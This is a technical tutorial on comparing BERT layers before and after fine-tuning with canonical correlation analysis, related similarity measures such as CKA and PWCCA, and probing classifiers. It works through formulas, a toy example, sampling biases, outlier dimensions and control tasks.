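# Using canonical correlation analysis and probing together to study BERT

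## What the two methods ask of BERT

BERT is a neural language model that Google researchers released in 2018. It turns each word of a text into a list of several hundred numbers, which a program built on top can use to classify the text, label its words or find the answer to a question in it. The model learns these numbers in training, so nobody chose what each one stands for. Researchers use two families of methods to find out what information the numbers contain. In probing, they train a small classifier to predict a chosen property, such as part of speech, from the numbers inside the model. With similarity measures, they score how alike two sets of internal numbers are, without using any labels. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical technique from the 1930s, is one of these similarity measures.

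### How BERT turns text into vectors

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described the model in two sizes. BERT-base, the more relevant one here, has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. Both are Transformers, a type of network that processes all the words of a text at once instead of one after another.

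A tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. For each token, BERT-base looks up a vector of 768 numbers, then adds a second vector for the token's position and a third that marks which of two input sentences the token belongs to. The sum enters layer 1. Every layer replaces each token's vector with 768 new numbers, computed from all the tokens in the sequence, to the left and to the right, through a mechanism called self-attention.

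The vector for a word therefore depends on the sentence around it, which was not true of older word vectors. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) gives the example of *bear*, whose noun and verb are unrelated in meaning. A static embedding has one fixed vector per word, so it uses the same vector for both. BERT produces different vectors for *bear* in "a brown bear" and "I can't bear it".

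BERT is trained in two stages. For the first, pretraining, Devlin and colleagues used about 3.3 billion words of unlabeled text from English Wikipedia and a corpus of books. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to recover them from the words on both sides, which makes BERT a masked language model. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. They used this mixture because the blank marker never appears in later use, so training only on blanks would create a mismatch between pretraining and use. The model also learned to tell whether the second of two sentences had followed the first in the source, which was true of half the pairs.

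BERT's pretraining uses no part-of-speech labels. If its vectors separate nouns from verbs, that may be because the distinction helps predict missing words, or simply because the vectors still encode which word each one represents, which is enough to determine the part of speech for most words.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, a user adds one small output layer and continues training on labelled examples of a single task. This training can change all the parameters, including those of the 12 original layers. One standard task is to judge whether a sentence expresses positive or negative sentiment. Its dataset, SST-2, has about 67,000 training sentences, and Devlin and colleagues trained on them three times. They wrote that anyone starting from the pretrained model could replicate any result in their paper within an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's rented AI hardware.

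That low cost, together with the public code and weights, makes BERT convenient to study, because a researcher can fine-tune many versions from the same pretrained weights and see what changed. Its early successors kept much of its architecture. According to Li, RoBERTa has the same architecture but uses more training data and drops the next-sentence task, while XLNet has a different pretraining task. Both produce one vector per token per layer, so the same analyses apply to them.

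### One matrix per layer

Suppose a researcher wants to know how fine-tuning for sentiment affects the part-of-speech information in layer 6. Both methods start the same way. She chooses a fixed list of sentences containing, say, 10,000 words, runs them through the pretrained model without changing any parameters, and records the 768 numbers that layer 6 produces for each word. This gives her a table of 10,000 rows and 768 columns.

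In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define a layer's representation as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron (here, one of the layer's 768 output numbers). Running a set of sentences through BERT-base gives 12 such matrices, one per layer, and running the same sentences through the fine-tuned model gives 12 more. Row 4,217, for example, corresponds to the same word in the same sentence in all 24 matrices.

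When a word spans several tokens, the researcher has to choose which vector represents it. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, used the vector of the last token. For a property of whole sentences, the matrix has one row per sentence instead. That row could be the vector of the special marker that opens every BERT input, which sentence classifiers built on BERT take as their input. But Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence until BERT is fine-tuned, so comparing it before and after fine-tuning would compare a vector that does not yet represent the sentence with one that does.

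Although the rows match across models, the columns may not. A fine-tuned BERT's columns start out matched to the pretrained model's because it began as a copy. But if two BERTs were trained from different seeds (random starting points), column 5 of one has no particular relation to column 5 of the other. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this on a toy case in *SVCCA*. They trained two small networks with four hidden layers on the same task from different seeds and plotted the most active neurons of each over the dataset. The two sets of curves looked quite different. When they mixed the neurons of each network linearly to align the two networks, the leading curves almost coincided, apart from a few flipped signs, a similarity that a neuron-by-neuron comparison would have almost entirely missed.

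### Can a classifier recover part of speech from layer 6?

To train a probe, the researcher needs a label for every row, such as noun, verb or adjective. The widely used Universal Dependencies scheme has 17 such tags. The simplest probe is linear. For each tag, it computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers plus a constant, then predicts the tag with the highest sum. With 17 tags, the probe has 13,073 parameters to train, while BERT's 110 million stay frozen. The researcher trains the probe on some of the rows and counts how often it gets the tag right on the rest. She then trains and tests a new probe in the same way on layer 6 of the fine-tuned model.

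Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, since they take a measurement and leave the network itself alone. What exactly they measure needs some care. In the strict sense of information theory, a layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer beneath it, because it has nothing else to draw on. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the class of the picture, the error rate fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. The information had been there from the start, and the network had put it into a form that a linear classifier could use. (In BERT the limit applies to the sentence as a whole. The vector of a single token can gain information on the way up, because self-attention brings some in from the neighbouring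 words. That is how the vector for *bear* can come to reflect whether it is a noun or a verb.)

Probe accuracy measures how easily a simple classifier can extract a property from a layer. It does not show whether BERT uses that property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method, because researchers train the probe separately from the model and the model's own task plays no part in that training.

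Probing also requires labeled words, and labeling is routine for English parts of speech but much less so for many other properties and languages. A part-of-speech probe also measures only how easily part of speech can be recovered. If fine-tuning reorganized layer 6 around sentiment but left word classes as easy to recover as before, the probe's score would stay the same, and a researcher who had run nothing else might conclude that the layer had not changed.

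### How alike are the two versions of layer 6?

A similarity measure takes the layer-6 matrices from before and after fine-tuning and returns a score. It needs no tags, so it can be run on any text. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) describes this as one of the advantages of similarity measures over probes.

Before computing anything, the researcher has to decide which differences between the matrices should not count. Klabunde and colleagues list the usual candidates, from the least permissive to the most: changing the order of the columns, rotating or rescaling all the points together, and applying any reversible linear mixing of the columns. CCA ignores all of these. Roughly, it finds a weighted sum of the columns in each matrix so that the two sums rise and fall together as closely as possible across the 10,000 words. It then finds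 further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and gives the correlation for every pair. Other measures ignore fewer differences, so the conclusion about layer 6 can depend on which measure is used.

The similarity score measures how much a layer changed, but not what information it gained or lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probes tag the part of speech of 95% of held-out words correctly both before and after fine-tuning, and that the similarity score is 0.7 out of a maximum of 1. Then fine-tuning has changed the layer, but part of speech is about as easy to recover as before. The score alone would also be consistent with a layer that had lost much of its grammatical information, or with one that had lost nothing and gained a strong sentiment signal.

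Whether 0.7 is a high score depends on how similar two training runs of the same model are. Saphra and Lopez measured how similar two recurrent language models become when only the seed differs. They used SVCCA, a version of CCA that first discards directions in which a representation varies little. The score levelled off near 0.64, out of a possible 1. For their networks, 0.7 would have meant a closer match than between two runs that differed only in seed. The researcher would have to establish a separate ceiling for BERT.

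### Where the methods came from

Hotelling (1936), in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, developed CCA for problems such as relating people's scores on mental tests to their physical measurements. He wanted results that did not depend on whether someone recorded shoulder height with stature or with the distance from shoulder to crown. This invariance to how a set of measurements is expressed later made CCA attractive for studying neurons. Belinkov traces probing to 2015 work by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues on static word vectors. By 2018 several groups were using it on sentence vectors and recurrent networks, some under the name "diagnostic classifier". In 2017 Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA, by their account the first use of CCA to compare deep representations. They worked mostly with image classifiers but, as Saphra and Lopez note, also studied a recurrent language model.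 Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, criticized the plain average of the correlations because many directions in a trained layer looked like noise and pulled the average down. They proposed PWCCA, which gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the layer, and their experiments included recurrent networks trained on text. In the same year Saphra and Lopez applied SVCCA and probes to one recurrent language model, and in 2019 Voita and colleagues applied PWCCA to Transformers with different training objectives.

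In 2020, Wu and colleagues applied SVCCA, PWCCA and a related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), to BERT and several other language models, and found that fine-tuning changes the upper layers most. They described similarity analysis as complementary to probing. They noted that probes allow only an indirect comparison of two models, through accuracy on annotated tasks, and conceded that similarity analysis yields no absolute facts about a model. They proposed combining the two methods in future work to identify which linguistic properties are present in the parts of models that resemble each other. For layer 6, that would mean running the similarity measure and the part-of-speech probes on the same pair of matrices, which adds little work once the matrices and tags exist.

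## Computing the similarity of two BERT layers

The researcher now has two matrices for layer 6, $X$ from the pretrained model and $Y$ from the fine-tuned one, with matching rows. Computing the canonical correlations between them takes a few lines of code. It is harder to decide which words to feed in and how to combine several hundred correlations into one score.

### From sentences to canonical correlations

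The researcher first chooses which text to use. The score describes the two layers only on that text, so film reviews and Wikipedia articles can produce different scores for the same two layers.

Next she needs one vector per word. If a word has several tokens, she can use the last token's vector or average the vectors of all its tokens, as long as she does the same for both models. Using whole words also keeps the rows matched when the two inputs split into different tokens. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares language-model layers on clean and altered versions of a text, acknowledges that some of its scores mix the effect of new token boundaries with real changes in the representation.

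She then centres the matrices by subtracting each column's mean. Otherwise a constant offset that both models share would count as similarity.

The third step is to find an orthonormal basis for each matrix. The columns of $Q_X$ have length one, are uncorrelated with each other, and can be linearly combined to produce every column of $X$. A QR or singular value decomposition of $X$ gives $Q_X$, and $Q_Y$ comes from $Y$ in the same way. Each BERT layer ends with a normalisation step that makes the 768 numbers of each token satisfy one linear equation, so the centred matrix has at most 767 independent columns. The researcher should drop the leftover direction, which contains only rounding error.

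Finally she computes $Q_X^\top Q_Y$, a table of the correlations between every column of $Q_X$ and every column of $Q_Y$, and takes its singular values. These are the canonical correlations $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots$

This is because any weighted sum of the columns of $X$, scaled to length one, equals $Q_X a$ for some unit vector $a$, and any such sum of the columns of $Y$ equals $Q_Y b$ for some unit vector $b$. The correlation between the two sums is $a^\top Q_X^\top Q_Y b$, and its largest possible value is, by definition, the largest singular value of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$. The next singular value is the highest correlation between a pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on.

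### Turning the correlations into one score

Raghu and colleagues used the plain mean. The other simple choice is the mean square. With $p$ for the smaller of the two widths, the formulas are

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i, \qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2 = \frac{\lVert Q_Y^\top Q_X\rVert_F^2}{p},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix.

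Both formulas give a direction that holds a millionth of the layer's variance the same say as the direction that holds most of it. SVCCA deals with this by a cutoff. It replaces each matrix by its leading principal components, as many as it takes to reach 99% of the variance, and runs CCA on those. PWCCA keeps every direction but weights it:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \lvert\langle h_i, x_j\rangle\rvert.$$

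Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical direction of $X$, with one value per word, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. The weights depend only on $X$, so swapping the two matrices can change the score.

Linear CKA skips the orthonormal bases and works on the centred matrices as they are:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

It is a close relative of CCA, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, showed by writing both in terms of principal components. Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th principal component of $X$, scaled to length one, and $\lambda_i$ a number proportional to its variance. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for $Y$. Then

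$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

Both formulas use the same overlaps $\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2$. CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of its two components, so agreement between high-variance components counts much more than agreement between low-variance ones.

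For each representation, RSA computes the distance between every pair of word vectors, often as one minus their cosine similarity, and then correlates the two sets of distances. With 10,000 words, each set has about 50 million distances, whereas linear CKA needs only 768-by-768 tables. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, cite a 2024 result by Williams that RSA on Euclidean distances becomes equivalent to CKA once it includes an extra centring step.

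Procrustes distance rotates one representation onto the other as well as possible and measures what is left over:

$$d^2 = \min_{R}\lVert X - YR\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_*,$$

where $R$ ranges over rotations and reflections and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Dividing each matrix by its own $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ beforehand removes differences of overall scale. Zero then means a perfect match, and the largest possible distance is $\sqrt2$.

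### A toy example

Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be centred, mutually uncorrelated vectors of length one. Suppose $X$ has columns $e_1$ and $e_2$, and $Y$ has columns $e_1$ and $0.6e_2 + 0.8e_3$. The two representations share one direction completely and a second in part.

The columns are orthonormal, so $Q_X = X$ and $Q_Y = Y$. The matrix $Q_X^\top Q_Y$ has 1 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.8 and their mean square is $(1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68$. Linear CKA is $1.36/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2)$, also 0.68, because all the columns have equal variance and so its variance weighting has no effect.

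Now multiply the first column of both matrices by 10.

| Measure | Differences it ignores | Original | First columns × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | any invertible linear map | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CCA, mean square | any invertible linear map | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SVCCA, 99% cutoff | any invertible linear map that leaves the retained directions the same | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| PWCCA, weighted by $X$ | uniform scaling; any invertible linear map of $Y$ | 0.80 | 0.96 |
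| Linear CKA | rotation and uniform scaling | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance, normalised | rotation and uniform scaling | 0.63 | 0.09 |

(For the distance in the last row, lower means more alike.)

The canonical correlations do not change, since stretching a column is an invertible linear map. PWCCA now gives the shared direction ten times the weight of the other, so the similarity is $(10\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0.6)/11$, or 0.96. CKA is 10,000.36/10,001, or almost exactly 1. The stretched column holds 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%, which is enough to meet SVCCA's cutoff alone, so SVCCA discards the other column and gives a similarity of 1.

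RSA is missing from the table because its value depends on the individual rows. Rotation and uniform scaling do not change it, whether it uses Euclidean or cosine distances. With cosine distances, however, it changes when all the vectors shift by a constant, unless the researcher centres them. Centring the distance tables can also matter a great deal in small samples. Suppose there are four words, with values in $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ of ½ or −½ in the sign patterns (+ + − −), (+ − + −) and (+ − − +). Correlating the squared Euclidean distances in the original example gives 0.03. Centring the rows and columns of both distance tables first, and then taking the cosine between the tables, recovers 0.68. With a large sample of normally distributed values, the correlation without centring would also approach 0.68.

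### Which differences should count?

The researcher must decide whether a layer still counts as the same after the columns of its table are stretched and mixed. Raghu and colleagues thought it did. In a simple network, the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map, so the network computes exactly what it did before. A linear probe can absorb such a map too. In BERT the argument is only approximate, because each layer also passes its input unchanged through a shortcut connection to a normalisation step that no choice of weights can fully compensate for.

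There is a separate argument for the same invariance that does apply to BERT, at least at the top. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models that score each candidate answer $y$ by the inner product $f(x)^\top g(y)$, where $f(x)$ is the vector for the input and $g(y)$ a learned vector for the answer. BERT predicts hidden words this way. Suppose two such models assign the same probabilities to everything. Then for any two candidates $y_A$ and $y_B$ the log of the ratio of their probabilities agrees too, which means

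$$(g'(y_A) - g'(y_B))^\top f'(x) = (g^*(y_A) - g^*(y_B))^\top f^*(x).$$

With as many independent equations of this kind as the vectors have dimensions, we can solve for $f'(x) = A f^*(x)$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. So identical behaviour determines the representation only up to an invertible linear map. The proof covers only the vectors that feed the output, so it doesn't apply to layer 6 of BERT. It also assumes that the two models' probabilities match exactly, which never quite happens in real training runs. Roeder and colleagues ran SVCCA with between 16 and 768 components on four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next word. The last layers were much more correlated across models than the three earlier layers they tested.

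Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should ignore only rotation and uniform scaling. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is sensitive to scale, and in the linear case it learns first along the directions of largest variance. They also observed that networks trained from different seeds end up with similar large principal components. A measure that ignores every linear map ignores the size of the components, so it gives the same score to two networks that match only in their large components as to two that match only in their small ones.

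To support this, they trained ten image networks of identical design from different seeds, then checked how often a layer's most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the mean canonical correlation, 9.9% for SVCCA and 11.1% for PWCCA.

CCA's poor figures come from tests on convolutional networks. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformer encoders, whose layers all have the same width, every measure passed, and the mean squared canonical correlation did slightly better than most, including linear CKA. They also found that CCA missed differences in scale between the two kinds of sublayer in a Transformer. The test only checks whether a measure matches layers by depth, not whether its scores track what probes find.

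For BERT, there is no strong reason to drop CCA in favour of CKA, and both are quick to compute. A high CCA score with a low CKA score would suggest that fine-tuning kept the same directions but changed how much variance lies along each one. Recent work on larger models has tended to use CKA. For example, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of 14 language models, uses linear CKA as its main measure and SVCCA as a check.

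### Unrelated layers do not score zero

CCA searches for the best-matching directions, and with hundreds of columns to mix it will find some match in pure noise. If $X$ and $Y$ have nothing to do with each other, the expected mean squared correlation is about

$$\frac{q}{n-1},$$

where $q$ is the width of the second representation and $n$ the number of rows. For two 768-dimensional layers and 5,000 tokens that is 0.15. For 100,000 tokens it is 0.008.

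The plain mean looks worse. Under random matrix theory, unrelated, normally distributed data would give a mean of about 0.34 with 5,000 tokens, and still about 0.24 with the 10,000 words of the layer-6 example. With 5,000 tokens, the largest of the 768 correlations would be near 0.72, so someone who reported only the top few could wrongly report a strong relationship between BERT and random numbers.

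CCA breaks down entirely with very few rows. If a researcher compares 768-dimensional sentence vectors for 500 sentences, each centred matrix has more columns than rows. Its columns can then be combined to produce any centred pattern over the sentences, so all the usable correlations equal exactly 1. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that once the width reaches the number of rows, any measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score to every full-rank representation. Some overlap is forced even when there are more rows than columns. With 1,000 rows, two 768-dimensional layers must share at least 537 directions, because their centred columns lie in a space of only 999 dimensions.

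To estimate how much of the score is due to chance, the researcher shuffles the rows of $Y$, so that each word in $X$ is paired with a random word in $Y$, and computes the score again. She can check how far the real score is above this chance score, but she cannot simply subtract one from the other, because the inflation shrinks as the true correlations approach 1. *Convergence Without Understanding* uses a permutation test of this kind for its key comparisons, along with bootstrap intervals, which are found by recomputing the average score on many resampled datasets.

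A researcher can use held-out data to test more directly whether the correlations are due to chance. She finds the canonical directions on one half of the text, applies the same weights to the other half, and computes the correlations there. Directions that matched by chance in the first half will have correlations near zero in the second.

Both checks go wrong if she treats tokens as independent. A set of 100,000 tokens might come from 5,000 sentences of 20 tokens each. Self-attention has mixed information between the words of each sentence, so their vectors resemble each other, and frequent words such as *the* contribute thousands of similar rows. The effective sample is therefore smaller than 100,000, and the real floor is higher than the one the formula gives. A held-out split should keep all the tokens of a sentence on the same side. For the shuffle, she can swap whole sentences of equal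 length, which preserves each word's neighbours and position. The score after this shuffle will include any similarity that arises only because both layers encode position.

The ordinary CKA formula also drifts towards 1 as columns come to outnumber rows, even for random matrices, as described in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). A corrected estimator removes this drift. It ranges from −1 to 1, so it can be slightly negative. For image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found linear CKA stable across 500 random subsets of 10,000 images each. A variant that focuses on close neighbours was slightly less stable, even with 30,000 images.

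Work from 2025 identified a bias in the opposite direction, which appears when the researcher sees only some of the neurons. According to Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, the widely used correction for too few inputs leaves this second bias in place. They estimate that on average it multiplies the true CKA by one shrinking factor for each of the two networks,

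$$s = \sqrt{\frac{Q}{Q+\gamma-1}},$$

where $Q$ is the number of neurons sampled from that network. The effective dimension $\gamma = (\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ is large when many directions share the variance and close to 1 when a single direction holds nearly all of it. If two perfectly aligned networks have an effective dimension of 300 and someone samples 200 neurons from each, the formula predicts a CKA of 0.40 where the truth is 1. Their new estimator corrects for both kinds of sampling, and in simulations it recovered the true value even from small samples of neurons.

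Kang and colleagues found the same underestimation for CCA and traced it to the principal components, which differ from those of the full population when the sample of neurons is small. Their correction assumes that the variances follow a power law. Both groups were concerned with brain recordings, in which electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the cells. Someone comparing two BERT layers can read all 768 columns, so this bias need not arise. It would return if she kept only a random subset of columns to save memory, or compared BERT with a brain.

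### BERT's oversized dimensions

Like the stretched column in the toy example, a few of BERT's 768 dimensions take values far outside the range of the others. *BERT Busters* (2021) identified two in BERT-base-uncased, numbers 308 and 381 counting from zero. The first appears in most layers and the second mainly in layers 7 to 10. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) lists the same pair and connects such outliers with how often tokens occur. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) found that 96.6% of BERT-base vectors had their lowest value in a different dimension, 557. Since the reported dimensions differ, it is safer to look for outliers in one's own matrices than to copy the numbers from a paper.

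Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much these "rogue dimensions" affect similarity scores. They drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text and calculated how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine similarity. In layers 2 to 12 of BERT, a single dimension contributed between 67% and 88% of the total (79% in layer 6).

Timkey and van Schijndel then deleted that one dimension and checked whether the same pairs of tokens were still similar. The new cosine similarities explained under 5% of the variation in the old ones in layer 11, and about 34% in layer 6. In such layers, RSA based on cosine similarity would largely compare two models on one dimension out of 768. They also found that the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity do not dominate the model's predictions to the same degree, although the mismatch was milder in BERT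 than in GPT-2 or XLNet. The rogue dimensions responded especially to full stops and to the first position in the input.

How far this applies to CKA depends on why a dimension is large. Cosine similarity is affected by a column whose values are all far from zero, even if they hardly vary. CKA subtracts each column's mean, so a column can distort it only through its variance. Timkey and van Schijndel did not test CKA, but they did test Euclidean distance, which also ignores a constant offset. Deleting the dimension with the most variance made little difference in most layers of BERT. In layer 6, for example, the remaining dimensions still explained 98.8% of the variation in distances. The exceptions were layer 10, at 76%, and layer 11, at 43%. CKA on BERT is probably most distorted in those two layers, which matters because fine-tuning changes the upper layers most.

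The distortion can raise or lower CKA. If both models have the same oversized column, as a pretrained BERT and its fine-tuned copy may well do, the score moves towards 1, as it did in the toy example. If only one has it, the score drops sharply. For example, if $X$ consists of the columns $e_1$ and $e_2$, and $Y$ contains the same two columns plus $10e_3$, both canonical correlations are 1 because $Y$ contains everything in $X$, but linear CKA is only 0.014. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives the general case, in which irrelevant high-variance noise lowers CKA between otherwise identical representations.

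Rescaling a column does not affect plain CCA, and an outlier column counts as at most one direction among 768. In SVCCA, however, a column with enough variance can account for most of the 99% of variance retained, excluding directions that would otherwise have been kept. The researcher should therefore check how many components remain after the cutoff.

The simplest remedy is to standardise the columns by centring each one and dividing it by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel compared this with removing the top principal components and with replacing values by ranks, and judged each method by how well the resulting word similarities agreed with human ratings. Standardising worked best overall, though it did not help in BERT's earliest layers. It also makes CKA depend on the choice of axes, so CKA is no longer invariant to rotation. This is tolerable for BERT because the outliers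 lie on individual axes.

*How Perturbations Propagate* uses the other common remedy, which is to remove the five columns with the highest variance on the clean text from both matrices before computing CKA. That works when both matrices come from one model. Two BERTs trained from different seeds may have their outliers in different columns, so the researcher would have to rank each model's columns separately. Whichever remedy she picks, she should compute CKA with and without it. If removing a handful of columns lowers the score for layer 11 from 0.95 to 0.6, those columns produced much of the apparent agreement.

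## Training a probe and checking what its score means

The researcher has to train a probe to find out whether part of speech is still easy to recover from layer 6 after fine-tuning. Training the probe is routine, but showing that a high score reflects something BERT learned is harder, because a probe can also score well for other reasons.

### From labels to a score

She starts with a labelled property, here part of speech, and freezes BERT. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, froze BERT because training could otherwise rearrange its representations to suit the probing task. She then extracts one vector per word from layer 6, which gives her the same matrix she used for CCA, and picks a classifier.

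If she splits her 10,000 words into training and test data at random, a common word like *the*, which might occur 500 times, will appear in both. The probe can then tag the test copies using the tag it learned for that word in training. Keeping whole sentences together, as she did for CCA, doesn't solve this. A stricter split also keeps some word types (distinct words, however often they occur) out of the training data and tests the probe on those. This works for nouns, verbs and adjectives, but English has too few determiners and pronouns to hold many out. With an ordinary split, she can at least report accuracy separately for words that never occurred in training.

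Finally, she trains the probe and scores it on the test sentences, using the same split for the pretrained and the fine-tuned model. One run is not enough, because the same classifier's accuracy can vary between training runs, by as much as 8% on a task of labelling the meanings of prepositions in *DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021). Zhou and Srikumar trained every classifier ten times and averaged the results.

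### Linear, edge and structural probes

For a word with vector $h$, the linear probe computes

$$p(\text{tag}\mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

Here $A$ contains the weights, $b$ the constants, and the softmax function turns the 17 sums into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the correct tags. Many studies instead use a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one or more hidden layers between the vector and the tags. An MLP can detect properties that no weighted sum captures, but it has far more capacity to memorise. An MLP with one layer of 1,000 hidden units has about 786,000 parameters, 60 times as many as the linear probe.

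Some properties belong to a phrase or a pair of words. In "Mary pushed John", being the pusher is a relation between *Mary* and *pushed*. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced the edge probe for such cases. The researcher supplies one or two spans of words. The probe combines the vectors within each span using a learned weighted average, concatenates the results, and feeds them to an MLP that outputs a separate probability for each label. The probe has no access to vectors outside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from what BERT encoded in the vectors inside them. Because the researcher supplies the spans, the score measures only how well the probe labels them and isn't comparable with the score of a parser that has to find the phrases first.

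Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a layer's geometry contains whole parse trees. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", *chef* is one link from *was*, while *store* is four links away despite standing right next to it. The structural probe looks for a matrix $B$ that makes squared distances between word vectors match these tree distances:

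$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \bigl(B(h_i-h_j)\bigr)^\top \bigl(B(h_i-h_j)\bigr).$$

Training minimises the average gap over all pairs of words in all sentences,

$$\min_B \sum_\ell \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\bigl|\,d_T(w_i,w_j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\,\bigr|,$$

where $d_T$ is the tree distance and $|s_\ell|$ the length of sentence $\ell$. The matrix $B$ learns which directions of the layer reflect syntactic distance and how much to stretch each one, and it shrinks or discards the others. Squared distances suit trees well. If every link were a step of length one, perpendicular to all other links, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words would be exactly the number of links between them. Hewitt and Manning also found that squared distances worked better in practice.

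To score the probe, Hewitt and Manning connected the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and counted the correct links. On layer 7 of BERT-base, 79.8% were correct. Accuracy stopped improving when $B$ used more than 64 or 128 of the 768 available dimensions. The distances don't give the direction of a link, so they trained a second probe to estimate each word's depth in the tree from the length of its transformed vector. On the same layer, it found the root of the sentence 88.0% of the time. The distances also don't give the type of each link, such as subject or object, which *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) set out to address.

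### What the words and the architecture contribute

To measure how much context adds to the word alone, Tenney and colleagues trained each edge probe a second time on BERT's context-free token embeddings. For part of speech, the probe on those embeddings reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, out of 100) of 88.4, compared with 96.7 for BERT-base. Context therefore added 8.3 points. It added 18.3 points for labelling phrases, where the score rose from 68.4 to 86.7. On a set of difficult pronoun puzzles, the score rose from 54.3 to 54.9, a difference well within the margin of error.

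Part of that gain may come from the architecture. A network with random weights also mixes neighbouring words into each vector, without having learned anything about language. Tenney and colleagues tested this on ELMo, a slightly older model with two recurrent layers on top of context-free word vectors. They kept the word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. The resulting model still clearly beat the word vectors alone. The learned weights accounted for just over 70% of ELMo's total improvement, and the architecture for the rest.

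Hewitt and Manning found that their structural probe got 59.8% of the links right when applied to an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors. Linking each word to the next got 48.9% right. BERT's 79.8% is still a substantial improvement over the untrained layer's score, which is the fair baseline. For layer 6, the researcher can build a similar baseline by keeping BERT's trained embeddings and randomising the layers above them.

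### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much the probe itself memorises, which neither baseline shows. They gave probes a task with no linguistic content. They drew a random tag for each word type, following the frequencies of the real tags, and relabelled the corpus, so every occurrence of *bear* had the same arbitrary tag. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

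They obtained these results on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

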